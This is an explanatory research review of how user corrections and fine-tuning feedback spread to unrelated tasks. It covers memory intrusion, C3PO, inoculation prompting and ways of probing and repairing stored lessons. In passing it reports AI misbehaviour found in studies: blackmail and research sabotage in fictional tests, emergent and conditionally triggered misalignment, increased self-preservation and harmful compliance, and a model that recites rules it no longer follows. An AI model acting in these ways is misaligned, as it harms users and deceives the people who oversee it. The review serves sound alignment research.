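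The checks also apply only to actions with outside effects. They could stop an agent from sending the shortened email to the wrong person, but they would not catch a contract summary that omits a clause.

### More recent models

In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. They created 200 users from more than a million real social-media events and had GPT-5.5 write the rest of each user's digital records, including chats and calendar entries. GPT-5.5 and Gemini read either the full history, about 400,000 tokens long, or their own notes of a few thousand tokens.

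| Score (higher is better) | GPT-5.5, full history | GPT-5.5, own notes | Gemini, full history | Gemini, own notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that should be personalized | 46.6 | 57.7 | 45.3 | 52.5 |
| General questions that need no personalization | 85.2 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 78.0 |
| Not raising a sensitive life event | 64.2 | 63.1 | 38.0 | 60.2 |
| Leaving out personal details where they are unwelcome | 78.5 | 73.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 |

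Claude Opus 4.8, which searched the history as files, scored 87.3 on the general questions. The tests are too different for a direct comparison with RPEval, but these models can clearly leave personal details out of many answers.

Notes made both models better at personalizing. They made GPT-5.5 less restrained but Gemini more restrained, so adding notes does not necessarily increase intrusion. The quality of the notes also mattered, since GPT-5.5 did worse with Gemini's notes, while Gemini did better with GPT-5.5's.

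In a test with short-term preferences that had expired, GPT-5.5 still relied on them 51.4% of the time when Mem0 retrieved its memories, compared with 25.7% when it used its own notes. Similarly, if a user asked for short emails during a busy month, a model could keep writing them short after the month ended.

### Do these results apply to corrections?

Most of these studies did not start with a correction.

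| Study | What the assistant remembered |
|---|---|
| Vahdat and Vaezipoor | Explicit corrections, and patterns in the agent's own errors |
| Liang and colleagues | Objections to being asked, and requests for speed, kindness or rigour |
| Chen and colleagues | The assistant's own proposals, which users accepted, limited, revised or ignored |
| *OP-Bench* | Facts and preferences from long conversations |
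| Feng and colleagues | Stated preferences |
| Jiang and colleagues | Preferences inferred from behaviour |

The findings about retrieval and weight should transfer fairly well to preferences inferred from corrections. Once "prefers short emails" is in the model's input, the model usually has no way to determine whether the user stated it or the assistant inferred it from an edit. Intrusion could even be worse with corrections. Vahdat and Vaezipoor found that agents more reliably follow notes phrased as commands, and corrections are easily written as commands. A command that doesn't specify when it applies would then be more likely to affect the wrong task.

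The findings about writing transfer less directly. OpenJarvis lost limits that users had stated, whereas an assistant that sees an edit without an explanation has to guess the limit. I expect notes based on such edits to be at least as broad, but none of these studies measured that. They also used scripted or synthetic users, so they don't show how often remembered corrections intrude on ordinary work.

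### How much intrusion is acceptable?

Reducing intrusion can make memory less useful. The most effective remedies tested in *OP-Bench* improved over-personalization scores by up to 20%, but they often lowered performance on a separate test of useful memory, by as much as 8.5%. Remedies that preserved useful memory improved over-personalization scores by at most 6.7%.

Chen and colleagues found the same tension in Hermes. With Qwen as the underlying model, turning memory on reduced unnecessary requests for confirmation by 24 percentage points but added 14 points to the rate of action on proposals the user had ignored. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the action. An extra question about a calendar entry is a small nuisance, but an unauthorized booking may cost money.

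The assistant can therefore require stronger evidence for some tasks than for others. Let p be the probability that a note applies. Using the note is worthwhile if

p > harm from using it wrongly / (harm from using it wrongly + harm from ignoring it wrongly)

For a draft email that the user will read before sending, the two mistakes might be equally bad, so the assistant should use the note if p is above 50%. In the earlier example, the probability that the next client email should be short was 60%, which is enough. For the contract summary, a missing clause might be nine times as bad as having to ask for a shorter version, which would raise the threshold to 90%. One shortened email is far too little evidence to reach that, so the assistant should write the full summary.

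## When training on feedback changes unrelated behaviour

Fine-tuning changes the weights that a model uses for every answer. If a developer fine-tunes a model on an email that a user cut in half, this can also make the model's contract summaries shorter, even if no memory system retrieves the correction. The user can't reverse this by deleting a note. If the preference were instead stored as a note that says "prefers short emails", the user could delete it and the next summary would be full length again.

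### How an edit to an email reaches a contract

Suppose a small training step makes the model write shorter client emails. Its effect on another task is roughly

change on task B ≈ η × (g_A · g_B)

Here η is the step size, and g_A and g_B list how strongly each weight affects the answers on the two tasks. Suppose a toy model has three weights, one for the length of all business writing, one for the length of emails only and one for the length of summaries only. Then g is (1, 1, 0) for emails and (1, 0, 1) for summaries. The step shortens emails by 2η and summaries by η, even though the training data contained no summaries.

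Nobody can inspect the billions of weights in a real language model and see how much two tasks overlap, but indirect evidence suggests that the overlap is large. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning on narrow sets of examples. The changes in activity on training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those on unrelated test prompts.

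Training examples, like the halved email, do not show which of their properties the user was correcting, and training makes all of those properties more likely. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals on ordinary chat prompts unrelated to maths. A developer who wanted only the capitals would have got the Spanish too.

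A user's explanation could help separate such properties, but training often discards it. Early methods trained on the improved answer and dropped the critique that led to it, according to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). Preference training keeps only which of two answers was better. Some newer methods leave the critique in the model's input during training, so the model can learn which change follows from which complaint. Tayal and colleagues warn that the model may also learn to obey incorrect critiques.

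### C3PO: training on where feedback does not apply

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) introduces C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization), a method that trains a model on one sentence of feedback and, at the same time, on requests where the feedback should change nothing. In one example, the user wants only code, without explanations, in reply to specific Python coding questions.

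| Type of prompt | Example | Where it comes from | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-scope | Write a basic queue class in Python | GPT-4 writes it | Favours an answer that follows the feedback |
| Near-scope | Is Python or Julia more popular for language processing? | GPT-4 writes it | Holds the model to its old answer |
| Out-of-scope | When did the Haitian revolution begin? | An existing collection of instructions | Holds the model to its old answer |

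GPT-4 first lists categories of request where the feedback might matter, then writes in-scope and near-scope prompts for each. The near-scope prompts are the hardest to keep separate because they resemble the in-scope ones in wording or subject. The model being trained answers all the prompts without seeing the feedback. It also revises its answers to the in-scope prompts to follow the feedback, and no person has to label anything.

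The training loss, which fine-tuning tries to make small, has three parts:

loss = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near-scope)

L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, −log π(old answer), where π is the probability that the model gives an answer. It grows if the model becomes less likely to answer as it used to. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much this matters. L_DPO comes from direct preference optimization, a common way to train on pairs of answers. For a revised answer y⁺ and an original answer y⁻, it is

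−log σ( log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)] )

where π₀ is the model before training and σ is the S-shaped function from the preference models described earlier. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the revised answer three times as likely and the original half as likely, the loss falls to 0.15. Nothing in this formula refers to any other prompt, which is why the other two parts are needed.

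Stephan and colleagues tested the method on 100 pieces of feedback, half their own and half from GPT-4. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, separately for each piece. The scores below compare each adapted model with the original. A score of 1 in the middle column would mean that the adapted model followed the feedback much better wherever it applied. The last column shows how much the model changed where the feedback did not apply.

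| Method | Followed feedback in scope (higher is better) | Changed elsewhere (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback placed in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus old answers to other prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Preference loss alone | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

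The paper's abstract reports a 30% cut in overgeneralization compared with putting the feedback in the prompt. The averages in the table imply a larger cut, from 0.50 to 0.15, though the model also followed the feedback somewhat less where it did apply. Without the two restraining loss terms, training did more harm where the feedback didn't apply, and the model learned the feedback less well.

Training the model to match its old probabilities for every possible next word, a tighter restraint than just making its old answers likely, made it much worse at following the feedback where the feedback applied. C3PO stores each lesson as a small set of additional weights. In a test of ten pairs of lessons, adding the two sets together worked about as well as using each on its own.

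These models are now old, and current ones would probably do better when the feedback is in the prompt. A more lasting limit is that all the feedback in the test was meant for certain contexts, and C3PO needs a description of those contexts to keep the feedback within them. Given only the halved email, GPT-4 would have to guess the scope. If it guessed "clients", the near-scope examples would train the model to keep emails to colleagues long, even if the user wanted those short too.

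### How far does a trained trait spread?

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured spillover across 24 traits, including cooperation, certainty, risk-taking and concern for the user. They used four methods to push three models towards one trait at a time, then scored all 24. The methods were an instruction, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded the trait.

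In the 237 runs that successfully moved the intended trait, the average change in the other traits, up or down, was typically about a quarter as large (median ratio 0.27). Stronger training on the intended trait also went with more spillover into the others. The ratio was similar for all four methods, so changes to the model's weights aren't the only cause. An instruction to be more cooperative also shifts other traits, but only while it remains in the prompt.

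The researchers then looked for ways to predict which traits fine-tuning would change. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual spillover, where 1 means the predicted order matched the actual order exactly and 0 means there was no relationship.

| Predictor of spillover from fine-tuning | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| An instruction to show the trait, on the same model | 0.58 |
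| The average effect of training the model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning towards the same trait | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data meant to teach nothing in particular | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect (how training on B changed A) | 0.18 |

The instruction is the most useful of these in practice because a developer can tell the model to behave as the corrections suggest and see what else changes before deciding whether to train. But the correlation is only 0.58, so the effects of training could still differ considerably from what the developer saw.

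The third row reflects changes that happen almost regardless of what the model is trained to do. Across many targets, training made one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, show less concern for the user, refuse fewer harmful requests and claim more often to be sentient. These changes largely moved the model back towards how it was before its developer trained it to be an assistant. Fine-tuning it on shortened emails might therefore weaken some of that assistant training, even if every edit was correct and clear in scope.

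Training a model on harmless traits can also have harmful effects. In all three models, fine-tuning for cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests, and fine-tuning a model to claim sentience increased its tendency to preserve itself. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once and used one language model as the judge. Their example answers never showed a trait in isolation, so some of the spillover comes from other traits in the examples. None of the training data were a user's corrections, but corrections also show more than one trait at a time. Fifty edits are also about as many as a regular user might make.

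### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes spillover in a widely used product. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched.

The company traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. This personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

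The cause was a training reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, not a correction from a user. Engineers compared answers to the same problem and found that, in 76.2% of the data sets they checked, the reward tended to score answers with creature words higher. Nobody had decided to reward mentions of goblins, but they happened to accompany the playfulness that the company wanted, much as the shorter email also lacks prices.

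The training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. Further training probably amplified the habit, because developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for fine-tuning. An answer rewarded for its style may mention a goblin, and fine-tuning on that answer makes goblins more likely in the next batch.

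OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool against mentioning them. A word like "goblin" is easy to count, but if the reward had favoured leaving out caveats, the change would have been much harder to notice.

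### The same code with a different explanation

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered a much more serious kind of spread, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment.

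One explanation is that a general change is easier to learn than a narrow one. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that making a model harmful in general takes smaller changes to its weights than making it harmful only when it writes code. Harmless examples can also cause misalignment. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, it also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

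One comparison in the original experiments is directly relevant to corrections given without a reason. In one version of the training data, the user asked for insecure code and said it was for educational purposes. The assistant still wrote insecure code, but *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes the result as showing no such broad harm. With a legitimate reason in the request, the code no longer suggested that the assistant was malicious.

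Other results make that contrast less clear. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which the educational version still produced more misalignment than no fine-tuning. It also cites a replication attempt that found the basic effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. The educational reason seems to reduce the spread of misalignment but not reliably prevent it, and the spread also depends on the model.

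Tan and colleagues turned the idea into a training technique called inoculation prompting, which leaves the training answers unchanged but adds an instruction to the prompt that explains the unwanted trait. For example, they trained a model on Spanish answers written in capitals, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in the prompt. When the instruction was removed, the model wrote in capitals but still replied in English. For models trained on insecure code, an instruction that described the model as malicious or prone to subtle coding errors greatly reduced the broader misalignment. The content of the instruction mattered, since a similar sentence that did not mention errors did not have this effect.

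The researchers argue that the added line makes the training answers less surprising, so training changes the model less. Suppose a model chooses between a long and a short email and gives the short one a probability of 0.1. Training on the short email raises its score in proportion to 1 − 0.1, or 0.9. If the prompt mentions that the client reads on a phone, the model might already give the short email a probability of 0.8, and training would raise its score in proportion to only 0.2. Keeping users' reasons in the prompt during training might limit spillover in this way, but Tan and colleagues did not test real corrections.

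### Later ways to hold a model in place

Research on emergent misalignment has also returned to C3PO's idea of holding a model to its old behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues compared five methods that a company could use when customers fine-tune its models. One adds a penalty for moving away from the original model:

loss = task loss + λ × D_KL(new model, original model)

D_KL measures how far the new model's word probabilities have moved from the old ones. The penalty prevented most of the broad misalignment, but the model had difficulty learning an artificial arithmetic task that required unfamiliar behaviour, probably because the penalty applies to the same examples the model is learning from. C3PO constrains the model only on other prompts.

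Mixing in random examples of good answers did not obstruct learning, but it reduced the misalignment less and made more of the model's answers incoherent. The best method overall mixed in answers to which a well-behaved model gave a high probability and a misaligned model gave a low one. C3PO's near-scope prompts follow a similar principle, since examples help most where the old and new behaviour would otherwise be confused. Inoculation worked well on a 32-billion-parameter model and less well on a smaller one. According to work cited in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in the reinforcement learning a company used for its own models.

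Some of these successes may be partly illusory. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. The model almost never gave a misaligned answer to the usual test questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for them in a coding template, which resembled the insecure examples. Further training on 10,000 good examples did not remove the problem. Even the models trained on code with an educational purpose misbehaved when a test prompt mentioned education.

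The mixture had taught the model a condition, which is what someone training on corrections would want, but a model may learn the wrong condition. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on recipes that contained poison only if the dish included fish. One model then gave harmful answers to questions about fishing trips and maritime jobs, but not to the same questions without a connection to the sea. Similarly, a model trained to shorten client emails and leave everything else alone could learn to shorten anything that mentions a client, including contracts.

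### Teaching the reason for a behaviour

In the work on insecure code, giving a reason made the lesson spread less. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wanted a lesson to spread further. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research in fictional tests. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in such tests.

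| Training examples | Approximate size, in tokens | Misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The assistant declines to misbehave in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The assistant also reasons about its ethics and values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| The assistant advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 3 million | 19% |

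The result from the advice examples is the most impressive. In these examples, the user faced a dilemma and the assistant only gave advice, yet training on them changed how the assistant acted when it faced a dilemma itself. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

The results do not isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the researchers generated the better answers under different instructions and the final rewrite may have improved much besides the reasoning. The reasons were also the assistant's explanations of its own conduct, whereas a user who corrects a draft explains their own needs. Most importantly, the experiment measured intended transfer, so better transfer to new situations is not evidence of less spillover. A model should refuse to commit blackmail in every situation, but a user who shortened one email may not want every document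 to get shorter.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, come closer to comparing identical examples with and without a reason. They fine-tuned a small model on maths questions whose final answers stood in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. In some versions, they put an extra sentence in front of each training answer.

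| Sentence before each answer | Boxed answers on other subjects |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A neutral remark that the question comes from a larger set | 62.5% |
| "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |

The researchers counted boxing everywhere as success, so by their measure, including a reason in the training answers worked extremely well. For a user who wanted boxes only in maths, the same result would be nearly complete spillover, and examples without a reason would have been much better. Even adding the neutral sentence spread the habit widely, and the researchers cannot explain why. This suggests that adding any fixed sentence to the training answers could affect how far a lesson spreads.

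This result probably differs from inoculation for two reasons. The sentence about boxes contains the word "always", so it describes a general rule. It is also in the assistant's answer, where the model learns to write it and then acts on it, whereas in inoculation the developer puts the sentence in the prompt and removes it afterwards. It would be useful to test whether putting "I box my answers to maths questions" in the same place kept boxing within maths. In a single conversation, the content of the remark about clients' phones narrowed the scope, and a sentence's content may have the same effect in training.

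A second experiment shows that a model taught with reasons can learn a lesson without applying it to unrelated topics. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to care about animal suffering, using everyday advice about food, pets and pest control. The model trained with explicit reasons showed more concern on new prompts than one trained on similar advice with only practical justifications. It did not bring up animals when asked about coding or scientific facts. But the training examples differed in more than the reasons, and the published comparison mainly measures how strongly the model showed the trait, not how often the trait appeared where it was irrelevant.

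### When examples contradict the explanation

A developer could also train a model on documents that describe a principle before training it on examples. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tried this with an invented job in which a model chooses ships for trading routes. They trained a large model on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice.

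When the two aims later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The examples had left open which aim took priority, and the documents had settled it. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the decisions (2%) with ones that clearly favoured profit. After this, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

The documents were also a weak substitute for examples of particular rules. When the fine-tuning included examples of five of the charter's seven rules, the same model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of such documents tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of their documents lasted through reinforcement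 learning, so the outcome seems to depend on both the documents and the training that follows.

If corrections work the same way, a few unexplained edits could outweigh a principle the developer had explained at length. Questioning the model might not reveal the change. After the 164 profit-seeking examples, it could still recite the charter, and its answers about its own preferences favoured rules over profit about as often as before.

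## Testing what a correction changed, and undoing it

Comparing an assistant's results on the same tasks before and after a correction is a better test of whether it has learned the correction than asking the assistant. A trained model can recite a principle that it no longer follows, so its answer is poor evidence.

### Four sets of tasks

These test tasks, or probes, should cover four cases: tasks where the lesson should apply, similar tasks where it should not, unrelated tasks, and later tasks with no reminder of the correction. The first three correspond to the kinds of prompt C3PO uses in training. For the fourth, the tester clears the conversation and keeps only the stored notes or trained weights, so the assistant cannot reread the correction.

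Writing these probes requires knowing the right scope. Suppose the user who halved the email has confirmed that emails to clients should be about half their former length and that nothing else should change.

| Set | Probe | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson should apply | Tell another client that a delivery has moved to Thursday | Half the old length, with the new date | As long as before, or short but missing the date |
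| | Answer a client's three questions about a product | Brief answers to all three | A long reply, or a question left unanswered |
| Similar, but lesson should not apply | Tell a colleague about the same delivery | As full as before | The reasons for the delay are gone |
| | Email a colleague notes from a client call | Full notes | Notes cut short because they mention a client |
| Unrelated | Summarize a supplier's contract | Includes the renewal clause | Leaves it out |
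| | Explain how to fix a spreadsheet formula | Every step | A missing step |
| Later, no reminder | Two weeks later, email a client about an invoice | Short, with the amount and due date | Back to the old length |
| | In the same session, email a colleague about the invoice | As full as before | Shortened |

The tester needs results from before the correction, because an assistant whose client emails were already short would pass the first set without learning anything. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether memory systems can delete or change a fact, also asks each question before and after the user's request. It gives credit only if both answers are right, so a system gets none for forgetting something it never knew.

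The tester also needs to know how much the assistant's output varies when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures this by comparing two samples from the same model. If the average length of colleague emails differs by 20 words between two such samples, a drop of 15 words after the correction is weak evidence of spillover.

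If the correction changed the model's weights, the test should cover every setting in which people will use the model. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. With reasoning on, they looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, so a developer who tested only that setting would have missed the change.

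### Why one score is not enough

Suppose the full test has 59 probes in the unrelated set and 10 in each of the others. Half of the later probes are emails to clients and half are to colleagues.

| Probes passed | Learned nothing | Shortens every email | Learned correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson should apply (10) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Similar, should not apply (10) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Unrelated (59) | 59 | 59 | 59 |
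| Later, no reminder (10) | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Combined score | 83% | 83% | 100% |

The first two assistants get the same score, but one ignores the correction and the other applies it too widely, so a developer would need to fix them in opposite ways. The combined score also depends on how many easy probes the test contains. With 299 unrelated probes, both faulty assistants would score 95%.

In a preliminary test of seven kinds of misaligned behaviour, Kaplan found clear shifts in two but no change in the overall score. Goel and colleagues report helpfulness and leaks separately for a similar reason. One memory system they tested, HippoRAG, gave helpful answers in 95% of tasks involving personal information but revealed something it should have withheld in 72%. Adding a filter to another system reduced leaks from 58% of tasks to 32%, but also reduced helpful answers from 75% to 70%. A developer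 needs both figures to judge whether the filter is worthwhile.

### How many unrelated probes?

If a correction causes an unwanted change in a fraction p of unrelated tasks, the chance of seeing none in n probes is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The tester needs 59 probes, all clean, to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. If the rate were 5%, the chance of a clean result would be 0.95⁵⁸, or 5.1%, with 58 probes and 4.8% with 59.

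| Rate to rule out | Probes needed, all without an unwanted change |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If one of the 59 probes shows an unwanted change, the tester cannot make the claim. A test that allows for one such change needs 93 probes. The two unrelated probes in the email example only illustrate the test. They are far too few to run it, because they would rule out only rates of unwanted change above 78%.

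The calculation depends on three assumptions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, states the first two for safety tests: the trials must be roughly independent, and the test inputs must represent real use. Fifty-nine versions of one contract request would not count as 59 independent probes. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of each question and treats each group as one unit in the statistics. To make the probes representative, the tester could draw them at random from the user's ordinary work. Even then, contract summaries might make up only 2% of that work, so all of them could be faulty while the overall fault rate stayed below 5%. Tasks where a mistake would be serious need their own test.

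The third assumption is that the tester notices every unwanted change. If the tester misses one in five, a true rate of 5% looks like 4%, and the test needs 74 clean probes instead of 59. An automatic check, like those TellOnce runs on an agent's work, can reliably find a missing renewal clause, but nobody can write such a check for every detail a summary might lose.

### Running the same probe again

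A language model's output is usually partly random, so it may include the renewal clause in one summary and omit it from the next. If the model omits the clause 10% of the time, it will still pass five runs in a row 59% of the time. The tester would need 29 runs without an omission to rule out a 10% failure rate on that task with 95% confidence.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how much a few runs can miss. They gave two small models 5,694 prompts designed to test safety, running each prompt five times and then 150 times. Of the prompts that produced no unsafe answer in the five-run test, 16.0% produced at least one in the 150-run test with Qwen 2.5 7B, and 3.8% did with Gemma 3n E4B. But the overall share of unsafe answers hardly changed between the two tests, going from 7.50% to 7.54% for Qwen.

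New probes are therefore better for estimating how often a correction spills over, and repeated runs are better for checking a particular task that matters. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples all the answers to the same question together, because treating them as independent makes the results look more precise than they are.

### Showing the user what the assistant stored

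When a probe reveals spillover from a stored note, the user needs to see the note before they can repair it. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends separating what users said from what the system inferred about them. For the halved email, the entry could have three parts:

- What happened: the user cut a 240-word email to a client to 120 words, without comment.
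- What the assistant inferred: the user wants short emails.
- Where it applies: all emails.

The user could then change "all emails" to "emails to clients", or withdraw the inference because they had shortened the email only after telling the client half of it by phone. In either case, the record of the edit would stay accurate. An assistant that kept only "prefers short emails" would have no evidence for reconsidering the rule. If the user had given a reason, the entry should keep their exact words, since a paraphrase could lose a limit they stated. Current products seem to fall short of this. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), deployed assistants let users inspect or delete some memories but rarely show which earlier information a memory came from.

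*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller version for coding agents. Each memory belongs to one session, one project or the user's work in general, and the user can drag it from one scope to another. The system prompts the user before it stores anything and shows which memories it has selected for the next task. Afterwards, a separate model call checks whether the agent followed each one. In the paper's example, the agent records a price of $12.50 as 12.5 although a stored rule requires whole cents, and the check marks the rule as violated. The user can then require the agent to use that rule on the next task. MemoSync also keeps each memory's history and lets the user restore archived memories.

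In the main trial, 132 people built parts of two rental websites with a coding agent. A third of them used MemoSync, a third used automatic memory, and a third shared an editable text file with the agent.

| | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Shared file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| How closely the stored content matched what people wanted | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
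| How accurately people knew what the agent had stored | 93.6% | 87.1% | 76.2% |

MemoSync did significantly better than both alternatives on all three measures. People with the shared file could read and edit all of it, yet they knew least about what the agent remembered, so giving users access to a growing list is not enough to keep them informed. MemoSync users inspected memories about 70 times on average, compared with 7 to 9 times in the other groups, and did not report a heavier workload. Some of the nine developers in a separate week-long trial, though, wanted fewer confirmations for simple instructions.

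The evidence on scope is weaker. MemoSync assigned the scope people wanted significantly more often than the shared file did, but not significantly more often than automatic memory. Because Zhang and colleagues chose two similar projects so that lessons from one would be useful in the other, they did not test whether MemoSync keeps a lesson from being applied where it doesn't belong. The audit might not catch such mistakes either. It labels each memory as violated, shaping the work, not applicable or having no visible effect. If "prefers short emails" wrongly shortened a contract summary, the audit could label that memory as shaping the work, and the user would have to notice the mistake.

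### Repairing a record instead of deleting it

Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, address a related problem, in which a coding agent acts on a stored record that is wrong, out of date or meant for a different setting. For example, a record might say that a branch of a project is unprotected, so the agent plans to overwrite the branch's history. Before the agent acts, StateWise does the following:

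1. It removes or changes one record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the plan changes, the agent was relying on that record.
2. It checks whether the record is still valid. It looks up facts such as the branch's protection, and asks the developer about anything only they can decide.
3. It replaces the faulty value only within the scope that the evidence supports, and keeps the original record along with the reason for the change.
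4. The agent plans again, and a separate check decides whether the new plan may go ahead.

The first step would also help with the contract summary. If the assistant drafts the summary without the note about emails and the renewal clause reliably returns, the note probably caused the omission.

Peng and colleagues tested StateWise on 150 coding cases, in some of which the right response was to stop.

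| Stored record | Correct and safe outcome | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong, repaired by StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Removing the bad record prevented most of the unsafe actions but did little to help the agent do its work, because it still needed the information. Similarly, if the user deletes "prefers short emails", that fixes the contract summaries but makes the client emails long again. Narrowing the note to clients fixes the summaries and keeps the emails short. StateWise did better than an agent with a correct record, so some of its success probably came from its extra checks rather than from repairing the record.

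The researchers also ran 32 sequences of four tasks, clearing everything between tasks except the stored records. After a repair in the first task, agents completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly and safely, compared with 1.0% when the bad record remained. The results are very good, but each test had only one faulty record at a time and used simulated developers to answer the questions. Only the user can confirm a preference such as email length, unlike a branch's protection status, which a system can look up.

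### Where to keep an uncertain lesson

Deleting a note should end its effect, since the model's weights never changed, but deletion is often unreliable. Goel and colleagues had simulated users ask five memory systems to delete or change facts through ordinary conversation. The best system, MilaMem, deleted 47% of the facts, three deleted none, and no system made more than 3.7% of the changes. The connections the researchers built did not expose every feature of each product, which probably made some results worse. Even MilaMem only hides a deleted memory from searches and keeps it in a log. *What should AI forget?* (2026) reports that users also often misunderstand what deletion achieves. After the user withdraws a lesson, the tester should therefore rerun the later probes to check whether client emails have returned to their old length.

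Training doesn't store a lesson as a separate entry that can be deleted, and later training changes the same weights again. A developer could restore a copy of the model from before the lesson, but it would lack everything the model had learned since. Training on opposite examples might only hide the behaviour, much as 10,000 good examples failed to remove the misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues had induced. Keeping each lesson in its own small set of added weights, as C3PO does, makes it much easier to remove, provided nobody has used the adapted model's answers to train another model.

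This difference matters most when the lesson may be wrong. After the user's remark about phones, the assistant gave "short for clients" a probability of 73%, leaving a 27% chance of error. Suppose undoing a mistaken note takes 1 unit of effort and undoing mistaken training takes 50. The expected effort of undoing a mistake is then 0.27 units for the note and 13.5 for training, so training would have to be worth over 13 units more than a note to justify the risk. If later emails reduced the chance of error to 1%, the difference would be only about half a unit.

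An uncertain lesson should therefore start as a note with a narrow scope, which the user can widen if later work supports it. Training is better suited to lessons that have passed all four sets of probes and that nearly every user would want, such as the correction of a factual error. One person's preference for short client emails will probably never qualify for training a shared model.
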